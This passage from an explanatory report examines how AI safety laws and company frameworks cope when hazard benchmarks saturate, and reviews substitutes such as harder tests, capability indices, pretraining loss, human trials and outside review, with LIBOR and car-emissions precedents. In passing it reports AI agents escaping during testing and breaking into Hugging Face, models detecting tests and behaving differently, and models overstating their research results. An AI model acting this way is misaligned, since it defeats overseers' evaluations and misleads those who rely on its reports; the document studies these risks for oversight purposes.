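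The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the European Commission's edition of the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, a year after the drafters' warning. The Commission says in a published set of answers that it may adjust the figure or add other thresholds. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions neither a new threshold nor any model designated because of its test results.

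### What the Code of Practice asks of tests

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta did not sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign must still meet the AI Act's requirements in some other way.

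The safety chapter doesn't prescribe particular tests, but signatories must use evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", including some open-ended testing to find unexpected abilities. A saturated hazard test probably wouldn't meet that standard by itself. Testers also have to draw out as much ability as a relevant attacker could. They must match the tools and harness that customers will probably use, so a developer couldn't reassure the regulator with results from a weaker harness than the one it sells. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's 99.9% would be more relevant under this rule than its 62.7% if customers had access to the same memory features.

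The Code requires companies to sort dangerous abilities into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier any of their models has reached. These rules prevent a framework from running out of tiers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no tier above Critical in cybersecurity, and Astra has already reached Critical. OpenAI therefore needs a further tier to satisfy the Code, and it may have set one out in documents for the regulator.

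The Code also requires a safety margin, and a company setting one must consider, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been. OpenAI's admission that it had underestimated the model behind the Hugging Face break-in is a good reason for a wider margin.

Outside experts normally have to evaluate the model too. A company can skip this if it searches properly and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip it if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the company has already found acceptable. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of both general ability and the specific danger.

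This exemption is the only place in the Code where a headline benchmark could directly affect a company's duties. A jump in a model's score on a test of general ability would be a reason to deny the model the exemption. A more dangerous model could still qualify if it and the model it is compared with had both saturated the benchmarks. The requirement to use state-of-the-art benchmarks should prevent this, as long as the regulator checks which tests the company chose.

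Under the exemption, a reference model released since the Code came out must have gone through the full assessment itself. This stops a company from approving a long series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, by comparing each with its exempted predecessor. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

### California, New York and Congress

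California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. They must publish and follow a framework for their frontier models that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any part outside evaluators played in them.

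No test result triggers these requirements. The company chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards, so the law is only as demanding as the company's framework. In Stelling and colleagues' comparison with other high-risk industries, the twelve frameworks had a median score of 18%, ranging from 8% for Cohere's to 34% for Anthropic's. A framework that matched the best score on each criterion would get 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. Frameworks often use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when they describe serious steps such as pausing development, which would make it hard for a prosecutor to prove that a company had broken its commitments.

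Thresholds for cyberattacks have similar weaknesses. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that many of these thresholds rely solely on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with little connection to evidence about real attacks. They also considered governments' own thresholds vague.

A company may also keep its legal framework separate from its better-known policy. Jackson and colleagues mention that Anthropic's *Frontier Compliance Framework* has risk tiers for cyberattack, while its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no formal threshold for it. The legal duty applies to whichever document the company publishes as its framework under the law. The company may therefore need no legal justification for changing the other document, even if that is the one journalists and critics read.

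New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue condition and the duty to publish a framework and follow it. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect in January 2027, so it has not yet affected how any company handles a saturated test.

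From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions. But only the legislature can change them, and that process is slower than the Commission's.

In Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above it would have to take part in a federal testing programme before release. Soares reports that in July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, American lawmakers were proposing that developers be able to suspend or shut down their models when facing severe risks. That proposal depends on someone recognising the danger in time rather than on a test score. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress.

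### Retiring a test and raising a threshold

The laws differ most in who finds out about a change to a framework, and when.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Explanation required | Changelog of how and why, for any update | Justification of a material change | Justification of a material change |
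| Deadline | Five business days after the company confirms the update | 30 days after the change | 30 days after the change |
| Who receives it | EU AI Office, with nothing redacted | The public | The public |

Suppose the company that makes Larch, the hypothetical model with a 200-question laboratory test, is large enough that all three laws apply to it. Larch's successor scores 97%, so the company wants to replace the test with a harder one.

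Under the EU Code, the company has to reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. A new model that saturates the main biology test would be such grounds. The company would check whether its methods still suit its present models and those it expects over the next 12 months. If it updates the framework, it must record how and why, and send the new version to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules. It must also justify the model's safety in a report to the office before release. If the company retired the test, it would still have to justify the model's safety, so it would need other evidence about biological risk.

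In California, a company's duty to disclose a change of test depends on how it wrote its framework. If the framework specifies the 200-question test and the 45% alert threshold, replacing them is probably a material change, and the company must publish the new text with a justification within 30 days. If the framework only requires "appropriate biological evaluations", the company can replace the test without revising it. Readers might notice from the next model's summary that the old test was missing. More specific frameworks create more legal work, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

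The company could also keep the test but raise the alert threshold from 45% to 98%, so that the new model falls just below it. California would require the company to publish a justification within 30 days after the change, but nobody has to approve the justification, and the law sets no standard for it. If the company released the model before publishing, it could argue that it was following its new framework, although a prosecutor could reply that the old, published one still applied.

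The EU Code is stricter about the substance. A company must explain how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable, and it may not proceed if the risk isn't. That would make it very hard to defend moving the threshold just above the new model's score. Adding a new tier above the old one would be fine, because the old tier's safeguards would still apply. But Europeans outside the AI Office might never see the company's explanation, since the Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

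The two approaches complement each other because a regulator that sees the full reasoning can challenge a bad argument before release, and a published justification lets independent researchers find mistakes the regulator missed. A public explanation would be most useful for changes like xAI's removal of its numerical limits in June 2026, because outsiders had used one of those limits to find a breach.

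### The gap between tests and real risk

All of these duties are based on the assumption that a company can learn something about real danger from testing. Test results before release do not reliably predict how a system will perform in the world, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Tests can make a model look more capable than it is. For example, leading systems have reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems while struggling to count objects in an image or recover from simple errors in a long task.

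The gap can also hide a danger when a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. A harder benchmark would solve saturation but not necessarily this problem, because a model can detect a test and change its behaviour whether the questions are hard or easy.

Lawmakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. This dilemma helps explain why none of these laws names a test or a score. Legislators avoided writing in a benchmark that would soon be obsolete, but they left the choice of evidence largely to the companies.

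### What officials have responded to

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office can demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Access to models may matter most when a test is saturated, because the office could run a harder one itself. But its capacity to do so is limited. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, 38 of them in its AI safety team.

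The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their special duties. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins by their agents. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Euronews article, reports that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and that its requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring.

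Uuk reports that the Commission has since asked for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This last question is the most relevant to failing tests, because companies rely partly on monitoring when their tests no longer rule out a danger.

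Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned in October whether the Act covers these incidents, since it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during testing. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal work.

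None of these accounts describes an official reaction to the saturation of ARC-AGI-3 or any other headline benchmark. Some official elsewhere may have commented on Astra's score, but there is no sign that it led to a regulatory step. The closest is a review of technological developments that the AI Office presented to an advisory body on 16 November. Uuk says it covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, but doesn't say which test results it included. If the office follows benchmarks in these reviews, it could use a sudden rise in scores as a reason to ask a company for its hazard tests, which the Act already allows it to do without waiting for an incident.

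## What can stand in for a saturated test

A company whose hazard test has saturated still has to find out what its new model can't do, and it may also have to convince a regulator. It can build a harder test, set problems whose answers the model has never seen, or track broad measures of ability, such as an index that combines many benchmarks. It can also run trials with people or let outside reviewers examine its internal evidence.

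### Harder tests

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures.

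At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common flaw was an automatic check that required details missing from the task description. In one task, the check required a function called "get_annotation", so it failed any working program that used another name. Other checks tested for features that weren't in the description.

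About 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed. A model that solved only the others would score about 84%, so the best models, at 80.9%, were already close to the highest legitimate score.

The models had also been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included details from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. The faulty checks lowered scores and the leaked answers raised them, so OpenAI couldn't correct the scores by adjusting them in one direction.

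*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) described completing software tasks unaided, the skill the benchmark tests, as a key part of the Medium level for autonomy in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had already dropped that level in 2025, so retiring the benchmark removed no safety trigger. For now, OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder leaks.

Replacing a test is expensive when the new tasks have to be long. Suppose a benchmark maker wants 50 tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours, and needs two people to complete each one to establish a human baseline:

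50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours

At a little over $300 an hour, the baselines alone cost $1 million. That excludes writing the tasks and paying people whose attempts fail. The work also takes months, during which models keep improving. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* mentions a benchmark on reproducing research results that was saturated 15 months after models scored about 20% on it in 2024. ARC Prize expects to need a successor to ARC-AGI-3 within a year of its release.

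Some replacements are much cheaper. For instance, OpenAI's newer browser-attack test used flaws that had just become public. This approach works in fields where new problems with checkable answers keep appearing, such as cybersecurity. It is harder in biology, where checking an answer may require laboratory work.

Ordinary work is another source of hard tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These failures put some limit on how much of a research group's work AI can take over. They don't rule out a specific danger,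 because a model can be bad at graphic design and very good at attacking browsers.

A harder hazard test is still the most direct way to rule out a danger, but the company has to have one ready in advance.

### Problems the model has never seen solved

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can do original AI research. It asks the model to invent something as good as a training method from a recent paper that the model has never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The first comparison was with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The tested model runs its own experiments, and its score is the share of the human method's improvement that it achieves.

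GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, so a developer who relied on a model's own account of its research could easily be misled. Two newer models that already knew of the human method did better but did not fully solve the task.

This design avoids a weakness of famous open problems. If a model fails to solve a problem that no expert has solved, the failure is weak evidence that it can't replace an ordinary researcher. People have recently solved Epoch's problem, so failing it is better evidence of a gap between the model and human researchers.

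Each problem is useful only for a short time, because newer models will have been trained on the paper. Researchers publish new methods all the time, so Epoch can replace the problem, but it then has to set up the experiments again, and scores on the two problems may not be comparable. A developer could still compare its old and new models by running both on the same fresh problem at the same time.

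A score of 15% is useful evidence against full automation of AI research, but it comes from one method. A model might fail to invent that method and still greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments for people who have better ideas. The test is therefore stronger evidence that a model can't replace research staff than that it isn't accelerating their work.

### An index of many benchmarks

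The Epoch Capabilities Index applies item-response theory to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI scores each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, and links the two scores with the same S-curve that describes single tasks. Here the constant a sets how quickly a benchmark goes from hard to saturated as models improve.

For example, if two benchmarks have a = 1 and model A scores 73% on the old one, its capability is one unit above that benchmark's difficulty. If it scores 12% on the new one, its capability is two units below the new benchmark's difficulty, so the new benchmark is three units harder than the old. Model B can then be compared with model A without being run on the old benchmark. If model B scores 50% on the new one, its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty and is two units above model A's.

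Epoch's program estimates all of these numbers together, and it began with about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. The index can outlast any single benchmark because models tested on both old and new benchmarks put the new ones on the same scale, while saturated benchmarks still help to place weaker models. The index costs very little because Epoch can reuse existing scores.

The index is still weakest at the top of the scale, where few benchmarks are hard enough. In Epoch AI's figures from the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 154, with a likely range of 151.5 to 158.4. The range extends almost twice as far above the estimate as below it, probably because it was easier to put a lower limit on the model's ability than an upper one with the existing tests.

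A company that relies on an index can also miss a jump in one dangerous ability. GPT-6 Astra scored only four points above GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch's index, but it solved 86 targets on the FrontierCyber test of real attacks, compared with Sol's 34.

The index is better suited to detecting faster progress overall. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations. In simulations, Epoch could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. That is quick for a statistical method, but OpenAI published the system cards for Sol and Astra eight weeks apart.

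### The objection about equal units

A rate of progress means something only if each point on the scale represents the same amount of ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no current measure of AI has such equal units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but the size of a step on a capability index depends on which S-curve the statisticians chose. With the usual curve and a slope of a = 1, a rise in score from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Another curve might fit the scores equally well and give different distances.

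Epoch also assumes that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from being shifted or stretched. Lewis points out that without this assumption the scores can show which model is better but not by how much.

The index can also mislead because benchmark makers design their tests to separate the models of the day. If new benchmarks cover a wider or narrower range of ability, progress on the index may appear to speed up or slow down even if the models are improving at the same rate. Epoch found that progress on its index became 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizons also accelerated that year. Lewis suggests that the same measurement flaw could explain both accelerations, in which case neither would confirm the other.

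An extra hour of METR's time horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. If it did, the increase from under five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress AI had made before.

Lewis accepts that a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same. The objection also has little effect on a claim that a new model is weaker than an older one, because that requires only a ranking. But it matters a lot for Anthropic's AI-research threshold, which depends on whether progress has doubled. Anthropic's slope comparison for Claude Mythos Preview assumed that points gained in 2026 were the same size as points gained earlier. A company could reasonably treat a steeper slope as a reason to investigate, but an ordinary slope is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

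### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that doesn't use test questions. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = −average of log(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 40% chance would have a loss of about 0.92, and at 50% the loss would be about 0.69. Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and cross each one only once they could better understand and monitor their models.

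Loss can keep falling long after models have saturated ordinary benchmarks, and a company can measure it during training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures OpenAI published for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact, and notes that OpenAI admits it had little text to test on.

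Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists examples from the article, with scores from Anthropic's own version of the capability index.

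| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

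Kaplan also objects that companies could shift the figure by changing how they train a model or format the test text, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of manipulating the measure. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, yet it could be extremely capable. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms under the limit and could use them all at once if it were lifted. They still support such a limit if a reasonable third party enforces it.

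Loss can't rule out a danger, because nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which loss. Anthropic and OpenAI also test on different text, so outsiders can compare how fast each company's loss is falling but not the losses themselves. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

The measurements give outsiders some information about models they cannot test. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, on the capability index.

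### Computing power

Kaplan's article also weakens the case for using training compute as a substitute. It attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, and it contains Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan adds that public estimates have typically been too high. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes a further line that many of the models used "considerably less", and says Anthropic has confirmed that the count includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir_Nesov pointed out that the very strongest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them.

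Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed to reach the same ability falls about sixfold each year, compared with threefold in Anthropic's example of a normal year. A small training run is therefore poor evidence that a model is harmless. Kaplan still describes computing power as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a company's total supply may be a better guide to how quickly it can progress than the amount it used for any one model.

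### Trials with people

A trial measures what people can do with a model's help, which is much closer to the feared harm than a model's answers to a set of questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

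That is reassuring, but a trial of this size can miss a real effect. Suppose researchers split 150 people into two equal groups, and about half of each group would succeed without AI. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 16 percentage points. If AI raised the success rate by ten points, the trial would miss the increase about three times out of four. Testing more people would help, but each person needs supervision, materials and laboratory time.

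The age of the models is the greater limitation. The participants used models from mid-2025, and by the time the results came out, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. By December 2026, the tested models were about 18 months old. The trial can help rule out a large effect from those models and weaker ones, but a company can't assume the result holds for the model it wants to release next.

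Old trials remain useful for interpreting written tests. If models score well on laboratory questions but don't help novices in the laboratory, the danger from amateurs is probably lower than the scores suggest. The relationship between scores and practical help could change as models get better at noticing novices' mistakes, so researchers would need to repeat the trials from time to time.

Trials can be much faster when the task is suitable. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

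Comparing two models avoids the need for a group that works without AI, and researchers can repeat the comparison with each new model. But the pilot measured one narrow task with a clear goal. Research also involves choosing what to work on and waiting for experiments to finish, so a company's overall progress may speed up much less than work on that task did.

### Outside review

Some of the best evidence about a model exists only inside the company that made it. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. An outside reviewer with access to internal records can assess that speedup and check whether the company's conclusions follow from its evidence.

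METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have found problems that no benchmark would reveal. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR criticised the size and framing of the staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

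Anthropic was less confident in its next report, published in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, notes that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Its best task-based tests of AI research had saturated. Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in its chemical and biological misuse filters for 11 months. Even a perfect test of the model's abilities would have missed this gap, because it was in the safeguards.

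In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

METR based this review on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. Those examples made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies rely more on monitoring when they can't rule out dangerous abilities, so a reader of the public report would have been too reassured about the safeguard that mattered most.

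METR had wider access for its November reviews of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This outside review raised a specific doubt about whether a model was still below a threshold, which a saturated test could no longer do.

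Readers can't fully check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected. For the October review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

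The reviews also came late. METR published its verdicts on the August report about 10 and 12 weeks after its release, and the models it covered were older than the report. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. That could shorten the delay, because the evaluators would see problems as they arose.

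Access to the evidence will not settle every disagreement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. Reviewers can find a miscounted survey answer fairly easily, but they must still judge whether the remaining evidence is good enough, and they may reasonably disagree.

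### Comparing the substitutes

Harder hazard tests and trials with people can help rule out a specific danger, but both take time to prepare. An index or a loss curve is available much sooner. Either can show that a company's models are improving faster than expected, but not what those models can't do. Outside reviewers can weigh all this evidence together, but they depend on the company for access and on someone having run good tests.

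| Substitute | Speed | Cost | Independence | Resistance to saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder test | Often months to build, then quick to run | Can exceed $1 million for human baselines on long tasks | High if outsiders write and run it | Low, since some tests last only months |
| Recently solved research problem | Quick once someone has found a suitable paper and set up the experiments | Thousands of dollars in computing, plus experts' time | High if outsiders choose the problem | Moderate, but each problem expires when models learn the answer |
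| Capability index | Quick once benchmark scores exist | Very low | High for public models, low for internal ones | Moderate, if makers keep adding harder benchmarks |
| Pretraining loss | Available before a model is finished | Very low | Low, since companies measure their own models | High, but misses gains from reinforcement learning |
| Trial with people | Hours for a small task, months for laboratory work | High for laboratory work | High if outsiders run it | High, but results become outdated as models improve |
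| Outside review | About ten to 12 weeks for METR's reviews of the August report | Experts' time and access to confidential records | Moderate, since the company controls access and redactions | High, because reviewers can turn to new kinds of evidence |

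## How to write a commitment that outlasts its benchmark

When a company replaces a saturated test, it can weaken its promise while keeping the same pass mark, because the new test is usually harder. Similar problems arose when lenders lost the interest rate that set payments on more than $200 trillion of contracts, and when the European Union changed the test behind its limits on car emissions. The change of interest rate went smoothly where contracts provided for it, but the way the EU converted its limits to the new test rewarded carmakers for inflating their figures.

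### LIBOR: a defined end and a named replacement

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow without collateral, based on figures from a panel of banks. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, banks mostly borrowed in other ways, so the panel had few real transactions to base its figures on (Federal Reserve, Federal Register, 2023). Some banks had also manipulated their figures.

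The derivatives industry's trade association, ISDA (2021), rewrote its standard terms to define when a rate has ended. One trigger is an announcement by the rate's administrator or regulator that publication will stop permanently with no successor. For LIBOR, another is an announcement by the regulator that the rate no longer represents its market and will not recover. The fallback then applies even if someone keeps publishing the rate, and neither party to a contract can choose the date. The LIBOR trigger is the closest precedent for a saturated benchmark, which keeps producing scores after they have stopped being informative.

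The terms also name the replacement. For dollar contracts, as the law firm Skadden (2020) explains, it is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government debt. Lending against collateral is safer, so SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR, and a straight swap would have favoured whoever was paying the rate. A fixed spread corrects for this:

fallback rate = compounded SOFR + spread

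spread = median of (LIBOR − compounded SOFR) over five years

compounded SOFR = (360 / d) × [(1 + r₁n₁/360) × (1 + r₂n₂/360) × … − 1]

Here d is the number of days in the period, each r is one business day's rate, and each n is the number of days that rate covers. A report for ISDA gives the same general formula for other rates. The median keeps a few days of market panic from distorting the spread.

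Congress later wrote the spreads into law as numbers. The US Code (GovInfo) sets the spread for three-month LIBOR at 0.26161 percentage points. If compounded SOFR is 5%, a borrower who owed three-month LIBOR plus 2% now owes about 7.26%. Under the Federal Reserve's regulation (eCFR), the contract's other provisions "shall not be altered or impaired", so the borrower's other obligations continue after LIBOR ends.

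ISDA also prepared for the replacement to fail. Sterling contracts fall back first to an adjusted version of SONIA, the Bank of England's overnight rate, then to SONIA itself, then to a rate recommended by the central bank or an official committee, and finally to the Bank of England's official rate. The last three fallbacks keep the most recently published spread. A separate rule covers short outages, so a missed day of publication can't end the benchmark.

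Many older LIBOR contracts had no workable fallback, and Congress had to supply one in 2022. It also cancelled fallback terms that relied on old LIBOR values or on polling banks. Those terms would have tied the contracts to the measure that had failed. A safety framework would have the same flaw if its backup for a saturated test were an earlier version of that test.

The switch from LIBOR to SOFR is a limited precedent for replacing an AI test. LIBOR and SOFR are both interest rates, and the spread between them is based on five years of data. AI tests may stay useful for only months, and a score of 50% on one has no fixed relation to a score of 50% on another.

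### Car emissions: a conversion that rewarded inflation

From 2020 the EU limited the average emissions of new cars to 95 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, measured with a laboratory test called NEDC. Suarez, Komnos and colleagues (2023), in *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles*, report that the gap between NEDC results and real driving had reached almost 40% by 2017. The EU replaced NEDC with WLTP, a longer and more demanding test that gives higher figures for the same car. Keeping the limit at 95 grams under WLTP would have made it much stricter.

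The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2019) therefore converted each manufacturer's target by a ratio:

2021 target = (average WLTP emissions in 2020 / average NEDC emissions in 2020) × 2020 NEDC target

A further step adjusts for the cars' weight. Suppose a manufacturer's cars average 100 on NEDC and 116 on WLTP, and its NEDC target is 95. Its WLTP target is then about 110. If it reports 121 on WLTP instead of 116, the target rises to about 115.

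Manufacturers could do this because the rules let them declare any figure at or above the one they measured. Compliance in 2020 still depended on NEDC, so a high WLTP figure did not count against them that year and loosened their targets for 2021 to 2024. The campaign group Transport & Environment reported that manufacturers also adjusted gear-shift patterns and tested cars with depleted batteries, but they denied any trickery.

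Suarez and colleagues found that declared emissions in 2020 averaged 4.8% above measured ones. Some of that gap was probably innocent, since a manufacturer that declares a slightly high figure is less likely to fail later checks on its production cars. Several manufacturers averaged under 2% and others over 6%, but we can't tell from the figures alone how much of this was caution and how much was gaming.

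The EU did protect its later targets. For 2025 and 2030 it used measured emissions, with a correction for battery charge:

2021 baseline = average over manufacturers of (measured WLTP / NEDC) × 95

The average is weighted by sales. Suarez and colleagues calculated a baseline of 110.1 and, after a 15% cut, a limit of 93.6 for 2025. Declared figures would have given a baseline of roughly 115 and a limit of about 98. The research group ICCT (2024), which puts the baseline at 109.8, notes that the manufacturers' targets for 2021 to 2024 did not use measured values in this way. The inflated figures therefore loosened those targets.

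An AI company that changes tests has the same opportunity. If it bases the new trigger on an older model's score on the new test, it can run the older model with a generous harness and later models with a plain one. Because the conversion depends on this baseline score, the company that will have to meet the new target shouldn't produce the score alone.

### Published drafting advice

Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing two measurable limits, one for risk and one for how well the company's protections work. When a model reaches the first, the protections must meet the second. The company should use a risk model to show that the remaining danger stays within a tolerance it has stated as a probability and a severity. The limits should include a safety margin, and the company should pause if its protections fall short. It should also specify those protections in advance, whereas many frameworks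 only promise to develop them.

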